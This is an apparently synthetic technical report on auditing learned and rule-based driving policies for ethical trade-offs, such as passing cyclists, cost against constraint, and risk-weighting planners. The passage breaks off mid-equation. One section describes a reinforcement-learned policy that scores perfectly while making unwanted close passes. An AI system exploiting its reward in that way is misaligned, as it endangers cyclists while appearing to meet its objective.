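# Auditing learned driving policies for ethical constraints

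## How an automated car chooses a manoeuvre, and what an audit looks for

In an automated car, software steers, brakes and accelerates for part or all of a journey. No manoeuvre in traffic removes all danger, and each one shifts danger between the passengers, other drivers, and people on foot or on bicycles. In a common case, the car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-way road while another vehicle approaches in the opposite lane. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) built a version of this scene with a lane 3 metres wide and a car 1.8 metres wide. That leaves 1.2 metres for both the bicycle and the gap, so the car must cross the centre line to pass at a decent distance.

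If the car pulls fully out and gives the cyclist plenty of room, she is fairly safe, and most of the risk (the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to a given person) falls on the car's passengers and the people in the oncoming vehicle. If the car squeezes past and stays mostly in its lane, the danger of a head-on crash is smaller, but the cyclist, who has no vehicle body around her, bears more of the remaining risk. Waiting is usually right when an oncoming vehicle is close. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a project on training data for driving systems, includes a practice question in which a three-wheeler will reach the cyclist at the same moment as the car; the model answer is to wait until the three-wheeler has gone by. But waiting delays the passengers and can also affect the cyclist. Experiments that Suryana and colleagues cite found that cyclists feel more uncomfortable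 and more at risk when a car follows them for about 20 seconds.

Someone must decide how far away an oncoming vehicle has to be before an automated car overtakes, or leave the training process to determine it. In the CARE-Drive scene, the oncoming vehicle was 8.5 seconds from collision, which the researchers chose as a cautious figure. Human drivers in a study they cite completed such passes with about 3.3 seconds to spare on average. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) reports that 1,166 cyclists died in traffic crashes in the United States in 2023, and that overtaking accounts for a disproportionate share of cyclists' deaths and severe injuries. Studies using distance sensors on bicycles have repeatedly found that many drivers pass closer than the recommended gap.

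### From sensor data to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design of driving software as a chain of separate parts. Perception turns camera, radar and laser data into a list of objects, such as cyclists and vans, with their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where each object will be over the next several seconds. The planner chooses the car's own path and speed for that period, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Most of the ethical questions arise in the planner, though a bad forecast of a cyclist's path can do as much damage as a bad plan. Each part passes a readable result to the next, so after a close pass an engineer can check whether the software failed to detect the cyclist or detected her and went ahead anyway.

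An end-to-end system merges these parts. Trained neural networks turn sensor data into a planned path, or directly into steering commands, without hand-written decision rules in between. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla made this change in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single network. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, acknowledged that separate modules had been much easier to debug, but said that "codifying human values was really difficult", as reported in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Without hand-written rules, the system's values come from the choice of training data and whatever score the developer uses in training.

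People use the term "end-to-end" loosely. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies it even to systems with considerable internal structure, as long as developers train the parts together around the final driving behaviour. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, trains its model end to end but keeps explicit representations of objects and road elements between the components (*Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving*, 2025). A separate onboard system checks every path the main software proposes. Waymo (2026) says it added this check because it is difficult to understand how a pure end-to-end network reaches a decision. Waymo has a commercial reason to criticise its rivals' designs, but an academic comparison, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), lists the same weakness.

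### Policies, costs and rewards

In decision theory, the state, *s*, is the situation at one moment, here the positions and speeds of the car, the cyclist and the oncoming vehicle. An action, *a*, is something the car can do next, such as braking or steering left. A policy is the rule, written or learned, that maps what the car observes to what it does next, so that *a* = π(*s*). A learned policy is stored in the trained parameters of a neural network instead of in readable rules.

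Engineers often set the problem up as a Markov decision process. In this model, the present state and the chosen action fix the probabilities of the next state, and every step brings a reward, a number that may be negative. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total,

E[ *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … ],

where *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number a little below one, makes later rewards count for less. The reward function is the formula that hands out these scores. A cost function is the same idea turned upside down: the planner looks for the plan with the lowest cost, for instance seconds lost plus some multiple of the risk to the cyclist. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, adds a complication that matters on real roads. Sensors have limited range and vans hide pedestrians, so the car never has the full state and must act on probabilities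 about it.

Malik, Khan and colleagues (2022) note in *How Do Autonomous Vehicles Decide?* that hand-written rules cope badly with situations their writers did not foresee, and developers have turned to planning methods that adapt more readily. One such method, model predictive control, calculates the best path for the next few seconds, given the limits of the car's motion and the obstacles around it. The car carries out the first step of that path, and the system then plans again. A car using this method might begin to pull out, then stop doing so half a second later because the oncoming vehicle is faster than it seemed.

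A differential game models several road users who move continuously, each pursuing their own aims and responding to the others. Here the planner has to predict what the cyclist will do if the car moves up beside her.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, much of it in simulation, to maximise reward. Developers of end-to-end systems commonly begin with imitation learning, in which the network copies human drivers, then use reinforcement learning to improve how the network handles rare and dangerous situations.

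### Limits and exchange rates

An ethical constraint is a limit the car must not cross for the sake of others. "Never pass a cyclist with less than 1.5 metres between you" would be one, and so would a ban on weighing people by age. A trade-off weight is an exchange rate: the number, written or implied, that settles how much of one good, such as the passengers' time, the car gives up for another, such as the cyclist's safety. The two come apart when the stakes on one side go up. Make the passengers later and later for work. Under a constraint the gap to the cyclist stays at 1.5 metres however late they are, and under a weight there comes a point at which the gap begins to shrink. (A very steep weight will look just like a constraint to an observer who never raises the stakes far enough.)

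A constraint can become a weight during design. Noronha and Oh (2026), in *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning*, describe a planner for passing cyclists that Noronha completed in 2020 as part of a graduate thesis. They began with a differential game in which the cyclist might always make the worst possible move. Solving the game identifies every state from which the car can still avoid a collision, and a car that never leaves those states is safe, at least within the model. But such a car also tends never to pass the cyclist, so they included the safety value in a reward and used reinforcement learning to balance it against time. On 60 test trajectories, their planner was in states classed as unsafe 31.6% of the time and took 233 seconds, while an earlier method that did not model the cyclist's reaction to the car was in such states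 36.8% of the time and took 199 seconds. Neither had a collision. Choosing the newer planner means accepting 34 more seconds in exchange for a reduction of about five percentage points in time spent in unsafe states, but nobody had to state that trade-off explicitly.

Traffic law raises the same choice. Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and Rus (2018), in *Planning and Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that a car must sometimes break a rule, for example to get round an illegally parked vehicle. An engineer can put the rules into the cost function, with a penalty for each breach, or rank them and have the planner break only the lowest-ranked ones for as short a time as possible. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 specialists about a car stuck behind a cyclist on a road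 with a double yellow line and an empty opposite lane. Only one, a specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said outright that the car *should* stay behind. The interviewees generally treated safety as fixed and obeying the law as negotiable. The sample is small and the empty lane made crossing the line easier to accept, but the interviews show that people who work on these cars may treat a rule as a trade-off even when it is written as a constraint.

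### Everyday driving and crash dilemmas

For years, much of the writing on the ethics of automated cars dealt with unavoidable crashes, such as when the brakes fail and the car must hit either five people or one. These cases come from the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram. Roff objected that they misdescribe automated cars, which make a long series of choices on uncertain information, most of them well before any crash, rather than one choice with known results. Roff added that a learning system can't find the right answer to a dilemma unless somebody has already specified it, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

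The philosopher Patrick Lin, whose defence of these cases Roff discusses, holds that their artificiality makes them useful because it isolates questions such as whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. Lin also observes that programmers, unlike a startled driver, have time to get the answer right. That seems correct, and it is equally true of the cyclist case. Roff's point about the missing answer applies there too, since nobody has agreed on how many seconds of delay a car should accept to avoid a given risk to a cyclist.

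Much of the field moved towards ordinary traffic, partly because of this mismatch with how cars work and partly because unavoidable-crash dilemmas are rare, while cars pass cyclists every day. Human drivers settle these cases one at a time, as the interview study observes, but a manufacturer settles them for every car that runs the software. A small shift in the gap those cars usually leave when passing cyclists therefore changes the risk for many people, and an outsider can measure that shift.

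### What an auditor can examine

In this report, an audit means that someone outside the developer's design team checks whether a policy keeps to stated constraints and trade-offs. The auditor may examine the written objective, the system's internals, its behaviour in chosen tests, and its record on the road. Each requires a different kind of access, and a company may well grant one and refuse another.

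The written objective is the cost or reward function, together with any hard limits and any instructions to people who rate the driving. The auditor needs the developer's documents or code to see it. If the planner minimises a written formula each time it plans, the formula answers much of the question, because the auditor can read the weight on the cyclist's risk in it. For a learned policy, the formula describes only what the developer rewarded during training, and the policy's behaviour can differ from it.

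Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser explain in *When Engineering Meets Economics* that reinforcement learning optimises the specified reward, whether or not anyone expected the resulting behaviour. Suppose a developer rewards quick trips and penalises collisions but forgets about close passes. A policy that clears every cyclist's handlebar by 20 centimetres will score perfectly in a simulator where cyclists never wobble, even though the developer didn't want that behaviour. A policy can also fail to optimise the reward, because training covers a finite number of scenes and engineers use approximations to keep the computation manageable. In a new situation, it may behave in ways that would have scored badly in training. Imitation learning may involve no written trade-off at all. The network learns to match human drivers, including their biases, so if many of them pass cyclists too closely, it can learn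 to do the same.

To examine a driving network's internals, an auditor needs the trained network and a way to run it and record what happens inside. Even then, the parameters are hard to interpret. NVIDIA's open driving model Alpamayo has about 10 billion of them, each a number. Training adjusts them jointly to reduce the error in the output, and nobody assigns one to the gap the car leaves beside a cyclist and another to the passengers' hurry. The gap results from a calculation involving huge numbers of parameters, many of which also help the car stop at a red light. The auditor can compute what the network will do in any one scene but can't look up a rule that holds for all scenes. Researchers do, however, have methods for finding which features of a scene drive a given decision.

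For a test, the auditor only needs to be able to run the software on scenes of their own choosing, in a simulator or on a track, and see what it does. CARE-Drive is a test of this kind. Suryana and colleagues gave general-purpose AI models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family an image of the cyclist scene and some numerical data, and asked them to decide whether to overtake or stay behind. They ran each set-up 30 times. They compared answers with and without a list of human reasons in the instructions, and varied the time to the oncoming vehicle, the presence of a car behind and the time already spent waiting. The reasons moved the decisions towards what experts had recommended, but the models responded more to some circumstances than to others. None of these models was driving a car, so the results are little evidence of how any vehicle on sale behaves. The method is still useful because it changes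 one thing at a time and relies on the decision rather than the model's explanation, which may be made up afterwards. Like all such testing, it covers only the scenes somebody thought to try.

The road record consists of crash reports, distances driven and, where the company will share them, logs from the cars. Part of it is often public, and it can be large. Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). How safe a system looks depends heavily on the comparison. Tesla reported about 5.1 million miles per major collision with its supervised system switched on, against about 0.7 million for a US benchmark, a sevenfold difference. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that the benchmark includes many older cars without modern safety features. Compared with manually driven Teslas, the advantage falls to 1.7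 times, and even this figure does not account for who used the system or on which roads. They want evaluators to count near misses and harsh braking as well as collisions. This matters for the cyclist because a car that passes half a metre from her elbow will not appear in crash statistics, and the only record of it may be in the manufacturer's logs.

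## Planners with written ethical priorities

Model predictive control chooses the car's path by minimising a written cost function. In *Coordinated Control Design for Ethical Maneuvering of Autonomous Vehicles*, Németh (2023) calls this method a convenient structure for building in ethical principles.

### Planning a few seconds at a time

A predictive controller starts from a model of the vehicle. The model is a set of equations that take the car's present position, heading and speed, together with a steering and braking command, and return its position, heading and speed a fraction of a second later. If *x*ₖ is the car's state at step *k* and *u*ₖ is the command, then

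*x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ).

Running the equation *N* times turns a list of *N* commands into a path. The time the path covers, usually a few seconds, is called the horizon.

The designers then write a cost function to compare paths. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, begin with one for a car that should keep to the middle of its lane without jerky steering:

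*J* = *C*₁ Σ *e*(*i*)² + *C*₂ Σ |*δ*(*j*+1) − *δ*(*j*)|.

Here *e*(*i*) is the distance between the planned path and the desired one at the *i*-th moment, *δ* is the steering angle, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are weights. A larger *C*₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car stray further from the desired path.

A plan must also meet hard constraints, whatever its cost. Some are physical, such as the car's tightest possible turn. Designers choose others, such as a ban on any path through the space a cyclist occupies. A solver searches for the list of commands with the lowest cost, *J*, among those that meet every constraint. The car carries out the first command, the sensors measure the scene again, the planning horizon moves forward, and the solver starts over.

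A plan that leaves the cyclist 1.5 metres of room three seconds from now protects her only if later plans can also keep that distance.

### Duties as constraints, consequences as costs

Gerdes and Thornton, two engineers at Stanford, compared the parts of this method to two schools of moral philosophy. The cost function resembles consequentialism, which judges an act by its results, because it adds up the results of a plan. Hard constraints resemble deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong no matter how much good they would do, because they exclude a plan even if it has the lowest cost.

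They think that costs alone would work badly. A planner that minimises injury to its own passengers would tend to hit a pedestrian rather than a car, because hitting the pedestrian would injure the passengers less. In an example they take from the engineer Noah Goodall, a planner that minimises total injury would steer towards a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the first is more likely to survive. This would punish people for wearing helmets. They also doubt that a car's sensors could supply the detail such calculations need. If designers weight a collision a million times as heavily as a turn of the wheel, the solver may also run into numerical problems and produce rapidly changing or extreme commands.

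Constraints have a different weakness. Suppose a cyclist swerves and the car can avoid her only by crossing a double yellow line. If both limits are hard, no plan meets them and the solver has nothing to return. Engineers commonly deal with this by adding a slack variable, *s*, that lets the plan breach a limit at a price:

minimise *J* + *ρs*, subject to *g* ≤ *s* and *s* ≥ 0,

where *g* is how far the plan crosses the line, in metres, and *ρ* is the penalty per metre. If *ρ* is high enough, the car crosses only when it has no other choice. Designers rank several limits by giving each its own *ρ*. Gerdes and Thornton propose that avoiding a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist should come first, then avoiding other vehicles, then avoiding objects. The car has to recognise what kind of thing is in front of it but doesn't have to estimate injuries. They accept that this ranking will sometimes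 give a poor result, for instance when a slight injury to a pedestrian would have prevented great damage to property.

With slack variables, a duty acts as a constraint in easy situations and as a very heavy weight in hard ones. An auditor has to check the shape of the penalty as well as its size. Suppose each metre over the line lowers the rest of the planner's objective by one unit. Under a proportional penalty *ρs* with *ρ* above 1, the best plan stays behind the line. Under a squared penalty *ρs*², the best plan always crosses it by 1/(2*ρ*) metres, because the penalty for the first few millimetres is close to zero. That is half a metre when *ρ* is 1 and half a centimetre when *ρ* is 100. Two companies could therefore both say their software "penalises" close passes when only the one with a large enough proportional penalty has written anything like a duty.

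Gerdes and Thornton would have the planner penalize most traffic violations from the start rather than forbid them. Human drivers treat the law this way when they roll through stop signs, and Google had programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit where that was safer. Gerdes and Thornton admit that designing a machine to break the law is unsettling, but strict compliance can leave a car stuck. They simulated a car approaching an obstacle in its lane. With hard limits at the lane edges, the car stopped and stayed there, adding to the obstruction for everyone behind. With a low penalty for crossing the centre line, it passed on the left, which the collision constraint allowed only when no vehicle was coming. With a high penalty for crossing the centre line and a lower one for crossing the road's edge, it used the shoulder.

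In *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) later used a predictive steering controller to drive a real car past an obstruction on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. The experiments show that the choice between cost and constraint changes what a car does, but they don't establish which choice is right. Discussing the 2017 journal article by Thornton, Gerdes and colleagues, Németh warns that principles built directly into a controller can be hard to reconcile when they conflict in complex traffic.

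### Ranked goals

A lexicographic controller does away with exchange rates between goals. It ranks them as a dictionary ranks words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. *Blameless and Optimal Control under Prioritized Safety Constraints* (2023) gives the usual procedure. For goals *q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₘ in order of importance, the solver works through *j* = 1, 2, …, *m* and each time solves

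minimise *q*ⱼ, subject to *q*ᵢ ≤ *q*ᵢ* for every *i* < *j*,

where *q*ᵢ* is the best value it found for the earlier goal *i*. If *q*₁ is the risk to the cyclist and *q*₂ is delay, the solver finds the lowest possible risk to her and then looks for the quickest plan among those that achieve it.

No gain in a lower goal can make up for a loss in a higher one, and this guarantee may be too strong. A plan that cuts the cyclist's risk by one in a billion beats a plan that saves the passengers an hour. Since almost any change of path alters her risk a little, delay would hardly ever count, and the car would tend to hang back indefinitely. Designers can avoid this by rounding the risks or by accepting any plan whose risk is within some margin *ε* of the lowest available, *q*₁ ≤ *q*₁* + *ε*. But the choice of *ε* decides how much of the cyclist's safety the planner may give up for a faster journey,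 which reintroduces a trade-off between the two goals.

Weights can reproduce a ranking if the list of plans is finite. Let *d* be the smallest non-zero difference in the cyclist's risk between any two plans on the list, and *D* the largest difference in delay cost. Any weight above *D*/*d* on the cyclist's risk gives the same choice as ranking that risk first. As the plans get closer together, *d* shrinks and the required weight grows, which brings back the numerical trouble that Gerdes and Thornton describe.

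In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) describe a planner that ranks road users by priority and reduces the collision risk of each in turn. They write that planners built on control theory offer verifiable safety guarantees but often need careful tuning and depend on policies fixed beforehand.

Researchers are still working out how to combine rankings with predictive control. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) uses a weighted sum to optimise a fully ranked set of driving rules, and *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) is about certifying weights in controllers with several objectives. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) uses tiered slack variables so that rules of different rank carry different penalties.

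### The Munich planner

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) describe a planner they built at the Technical University of Munich that also replans constantly, but without a solver. It generates a list of candidate paths, scores each one, drives the first 0.1 seconds of the best, and repeats. Each path covers the next two seconds, and the paths differ in the car's final speed and position across the road. In the dissertation that followed, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) argues that working from a list lets designers write the cost function in any form and keeps the process transparent by separating path generation from scoring.

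For every path and every road user, the planner calculates a risk,

*R* = *p* × *H*,

where *p* is the collision probability and *H* is the harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. It does this for each moment along the path and keeps the highest value.

The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A, hit by B, that change is

Δ*v* = *m*ᴮ/(*m*ᴬ + *m*ᴮ) × √(*v*ᴬ² + *v*ᴮ² − 2*v*ᴬ*v*ᴮ cos *α*),

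where the *m*s are masses, the *v*s are speeds (with A and B as labels, not powers) and *α* is the angle between the directions of travel. Suppose a car of 1,500 kilograms doing 15 metres per second runs into the back of a cyclist doing 5, who weighs 100 kilograms with her bicycle. Her speed jumps by 9.4 metres per second and the car's drops by 0.6. The planner then puts Δ*v* into an S-shaped curve,

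*H* = 1 / (1 + exp(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*₂)),

where *c*₂ depends on which part of the vehicle takes the blow. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and people without that protection. *H* is the probability of a serious injury or worse. The curve for unprotected people is higher at the same Δ*v*, so the cyclist does worse twice over, from her low mass and from having nothing around her.

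The formula ignores age, sex and damage to property. In the crash data, impacts on the driver's side looked worse than impacts on the passenger's side, but only because the driver's seat is always occupied. This bias would have made the planner treat a passenger-side impact as less harmful even with a person sitting there, so the researchers made the curve symmetrical.

Three terms turn these numbers into a judgement about a path that affects *n* road users:

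- Bayes = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) / *n*, the mean risk.
- Equality = Σ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2], the mean difference in risk over all pairs of people.
- Maximin = (largest *H*ᵢ)^*γ*, the worst harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely it is. The exponent *γ* is at least 1 and scales the term down to roughly the size of the others.

The planner multiplies the Bayes, equality and maximin terms by weights *w*ᴮ, *w*ᴱ and *w*ᴹ, adds them up, and adds further costs for slow progress and discomfort. Geisslinger uses small invented cases to show that a planner using any one of these terms alone would make choices many people would reject. With only the Bayes term, it would put a large risk on one person if that made the total risk slightly lower. With only the equality term, it would choose equal and extreme danger for two people over slight but unequal danger. With only the maximin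 term, it would choose near-certain injuries over a remote chance of a slightly worse one.

A responsibility rule gives less weight to people who cause danger. Each road user gets a number *r*ᵢ that is at least 0 and less than 1. It rises if a collision could happen only where that person may not lawfully be, as when a cyclist runs a red light. Drivers of motor vehicles always have at least a small *r*ᵢ because their vehicles bring more danger to the road. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that the rule treats a careless pedestrian the same as one running for his life.

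An auditor can find a fault in the 2022 version of this rule by checking the algebra by hand. The rule subtracts *w*ᴮ Σ *r*ᵢ*R*ᵢ from the cost, but the Bayes term has already divided each risk by *n*. Together, the two terms contain *w*ᴮ*R*ᵢ(1/*n* − *r*ᵢ), which is negative when *r*ᵢ exceeds 1/*n*. In a scene with three road users, this part of the formula would reward the car for endangering a cyclist who was 40% responsible, although the researchers wrote that their rule prevented this. Geisslinger's dissertation also divides the subtracted term by *n*, which leaves *w*ᴮ*R*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ)/*n*, and this can't be negative.

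The remaining rule sets a maximum acceptable risk. If any feasible paths stay under the limit, the planner must choose one of them. If none do, it ignores speed and comfort and minimises only the risk cost. Geisslinger illustrates the effect with a car behind a slow scooter on a country road, facing a stream of oncoming trucks. Without a limit, the car overtook because the cost function allowed more risk the further the car fell below its target speed. With a limit of one in ten million, it stayed behind the scooter, even though nobody had written a rule about overtaking or following distance.

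### A choice between two plans

In the earlier example, plan A keeps the car close to the cyclist, with risks of 0.01 for the car, 0.05 for the cyclist and 0.01 for the oncoming driver. Plan B moves the car further out and gives each of them a risk of 0.03. This example is simplified, because real risks are far smaller and the Munich software computes equality on the risks within each possible collision. For now, the maximin term has a weight of zero.

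| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean risk | 0.07 / 3 = 0.0233 | 0.09 / 3 = 0.03 |
| Equality term | (0.04 + 0 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.0267 | 0 |

The planner picks plan A when 0.0233*w*ᴮ + 0.0267*w*ᴱ < 0.03*w*ᴮ, which means *w*ᴱ is less than a quarter of *w*ᴮ. With equal weights, it picks B. With almost all the weight on total risk, it picks A, which gives the cyclist five times the risk of anybody else. A lexicographic planner picks B if it puts the cyclist first and A if it puts total risk first.

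Geisslinger ran an online survey to find weights that the public might support. In each of nine questions, participants chose between two ways of dividing risk between two strangers. The average weights of the 247 people whose answers he kept were 0.53 for Bayes, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. The ratio of equality to Bayes is 0.23, just under a quarter, so these weights select plan A in the cyclist case. Most of the participants were men, the largest age group was 20 to 30, and Germans dominated the sample. Geisslinger points out that an average of opinions is a compromise and doesn't show that anyone agrees with it.

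### Results from 2,000 simulated scenes

The Munich researchers tested the planner on 2,000 scenes from CommonRoad, an open collection of driving problems, some recorded on real roads and some made by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and with a baseline that has no risk term. In the 2022 paper all the ethical weights were equal. The 100 highest risks to vulnerable road users were clearly lower than under the selfish planner, but the harm to people outside the car from crashes that occurred in simulation was about the same.

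Geisslinger repeated the test with the survey weights and also ran each principle alone. The table gives the total harm from all simulated crashes, where one crash can add at most 1 for each person or vehicle harmed.

| Planner | Own car | Everyone outside it | Of these, vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
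| Baseline, no risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Considering the probability of a crash at all greatly reduced the total. Even the selfish planner nearly halved the baseline's total, since a car that avoids collisions to protect itself also protects the other party. The difference between the survey-weighted and selfish planners' totals is much smaller, at 0.33, which is less than a single crash of the worst kind would add.

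Harm to vulnerable road users fell more substantially, from 3.41 to 1.50. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm onto the automated car, but harm appears to have risen more in the table for people in other vehicles. Subtracting the figure for vulnerable road users from the figure for everyone outside the car shows that harm to this group rose from 3.16 to 4.23. That increase of 1.07 is about twice the 0.51 increase for the car's own passengers. These figures come from so few crashes that they may not be stable, but a manufacturer that advertised such a planner as putting its own customers second would be omitting the larger increase in harm to people in other vehicles.

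The maximin result should worry anyone who hopes to judge a planner by its stated principles. Maximin is meant to protect whoever stands to suffer most, but used alone it did almost as badly as using no risk term, because it ignores how likely each harm is.

Adding the maximum-risk rule to the survey-weighted planner lowered total harm from 15.21 to 12.00 when the limit was one in 100,000. A limit ten times stricter lowered it only to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this to the other vehicles following fixed tracks in these scenes, so that a car that slows down or stops may get hit from behind by a driver who would have braked in real life.

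The fixed tracks also limit what the tests can show about adaptability. Predictive control replans constantly, which is a good reason to expect it to adapt better than fixed rules do. But the fall from 28.68 to 15.21 is relative to a planner with no risk term, among road users who never react to the car, and the Stanford simulations involved a stationary obstacle. Neither project measured how well its planner deals with a cyclist who speeds up when the car draws level, or a driver who refuses to give way. The Munich team also left the responsibility rule out of its tests because the tracks were fixed.

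### What a readable formula leaves open

Gerdes and Thornton hope that programmers, regulators and road users can debate a car's priorities openly once those priorities are written as costs and constraints. This is realistic for the written objective. The Munich code is public, so anyone can confirm that the harm formula contains no term for age and that the risk cost gives the car's own passengers no extra weight. These planners may still not be fully auditable, because the weights are only one of the things that determine where the car goes.

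The predictions matter just as much. In the Munich planner, the collision probability comes from a trained neural network, which predicts a most likely path for each road user and a bell-shaped spread around it. In the two-plan example, with the survey weights for Bayes and equality, the planner chooses plan A if the network's forecast puts the cyclist's risk under that plan at 0.050, but plan B if the forecast puts it at 0.052. A 4% error in a learned component therefore reverses the decision, and inspecting the written weights would not reveal the error.

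Geisslinger acknowledges several weaknesses in these forecasts. They can spread into places where no vehicle could drive, which leads the planner to underestimate the chance of a collision on the road. The risk figure also leaves out the chance that the sensors missed someone or got their position wrong. The car calculates risks only for road users it detects, so it may assign responsibility to a driver who swerved to avoid a vehicle hidden from the car's sensors.

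The length of the planning horizon is another implicit choice. Geisslinger found that two seconds was a reasonable compromise between computing time and performance, and that one second was too short to judge an overtaking manoeuvre. In the CARE-Drive scene, the oncoming vehicle was 8.5 seconds from collision, so a planner with a two-second horizon would count almost no risk from it when the car begins to pull out.

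Harm estimates also involve judgements. The masses are guesses based on vehicle type, and the constants reflect crashes on American roads. The exponent *γ* strongly affects the size of the maximin term. A worst harm of 0.5 contributes 0.5 when *γ* is 1 and 0.03 when *γ* is 5. With the survey weights, plan A beats plan B by only about 0.0003 before the maximin term is included, so a difference of 0.001 in that term is enough to reverse the result. An auditor who knows that the maximin weight is 0.35 but doesn't know *γ* can't tell whether maximin dominates the decision or barely affects it.

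A predictive controller's solver may run out of time while searching for a plan, or it may settle on the best way of passing an obstacle on the left without evaluating a pass on the right. If no plan meets all the constraints, the slack penalties determine which ones the plan violates, and an engineer may have chosen those penalties to keep the solver stable. The auditor therefore needs a record of when the solver failed and what the car did next.

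The Munich planner avoids solver failures but can only choose from its list of candidate paths. If the paths end one metre apart across the road, the car may have to choose between leaving the cyclist one metre or two, even if the weights favour a distance in between. A longer list could include more distances but would take longer to score. On a laptop processor, Geisslinger's prototype needed about 2.7 milliseconds per path with all its risk and responsibility checks, or 0.27 seconds for 100 paths, and the planner is supposed to start again every 0.1 seconds. Nobody had optimised this version, and faster code would help, but processor speed can still limit how many paths the planner considers and therefore how much room it can give a cyclist.

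An outsider can avoid some of these problems by scoring the planner's output. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes a separate layer that checks an existing planner's paths against human reasons. One of its examples is crossing a solid line to pass a cyclist. But behaviour alone can be a poor guide to priorities. Geisslinger found that the selfish and the ethical planner chose nearly the same path in any one scene, and that the difference in harm emerged only over the whole set of scenes. Someone who watched a few dozen passes from the roadside could easily fail to tell the two planners apart.

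He suggests that auditors collect the scenes in which the principles lead to the most different paths. In some of the 2,000 scenes, the paths chosen under two principles were on average more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. A test built from such scenes would also work on learned policies. Li and Okhrin have already trained such a policy with the Munich risk cost, and the policy now selects the path instead of the formula.

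## Differential games and the weight given to other drivers

The Munich planner forecasts where other road users will go and then chooses its own path. The forecast is the same for every path the planner evaluates, so it leaves out how others would react to the car. This causes problems wherever people make room for one another, for example when a car on a slip road has to join a dense line of traffic.

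Suppose the car predicts that every driver in the line will hold their speed. No gap is then long enough, so the car waits at the end of the slip road. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* calls this the "freezing robot problem". In a complex enough crowd, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. Hesitating on a road is also dangerous. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, cite an analysis of Californian incidents in which human drivers had rear-ended the automated vehicle in 57% of crashes, many of them because it did something they did not anticipate.

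The opposite mistake is to merge too aggressively. A forecasting network trained on human merges may predict that the driver behind will drop back, because drivers in the recordings usually did so in response to a merging car. A planner that assumes the gap will open may drive into it when this driver has not noticed the car. *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) warns of the same error with a pedestrian whom the planner expects to get out of the way. *JPPD* (2026) adds that a fixed forecast can contradict the plan the robot then selects, since a small sideways move by the robot may change where the other party is likely to go.

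### Players, costs and solutions

A differential game lets the other drivers respond. Its players are the road users, and a single state, *x*, holds the positions, headings and speeds of all of them. If *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s steering and acceleration, the state changes according to

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ).

Each player also has a cost, added up from now until a time *T* some seconds ahead:

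*J*ᵢ = ∫ *g*ᵢ(*x*, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ) d*t*.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues simulated an intersection in which each car's running cost *g* was a weighted sum of penalties for leaving the middle of the lane, departing from a preferred speed, using the controls hard and coming too close to someone. Because *x* includes everyone, one driver's swerve changes the other drivers' costs and gives them a reason to react.

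A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can lower their own cost by changing only their own strategy. If *γ*ᵢ* is player *i*'s equilibrium strategy, then

*J*ᵢ(*γ*₁*, …, *γ*ᵢ*, …, *γ*ₙ*) ≤ *J*ᵢ(*γ*₁*, …, *γ*ᵢ, …, *γ*ₙ*)

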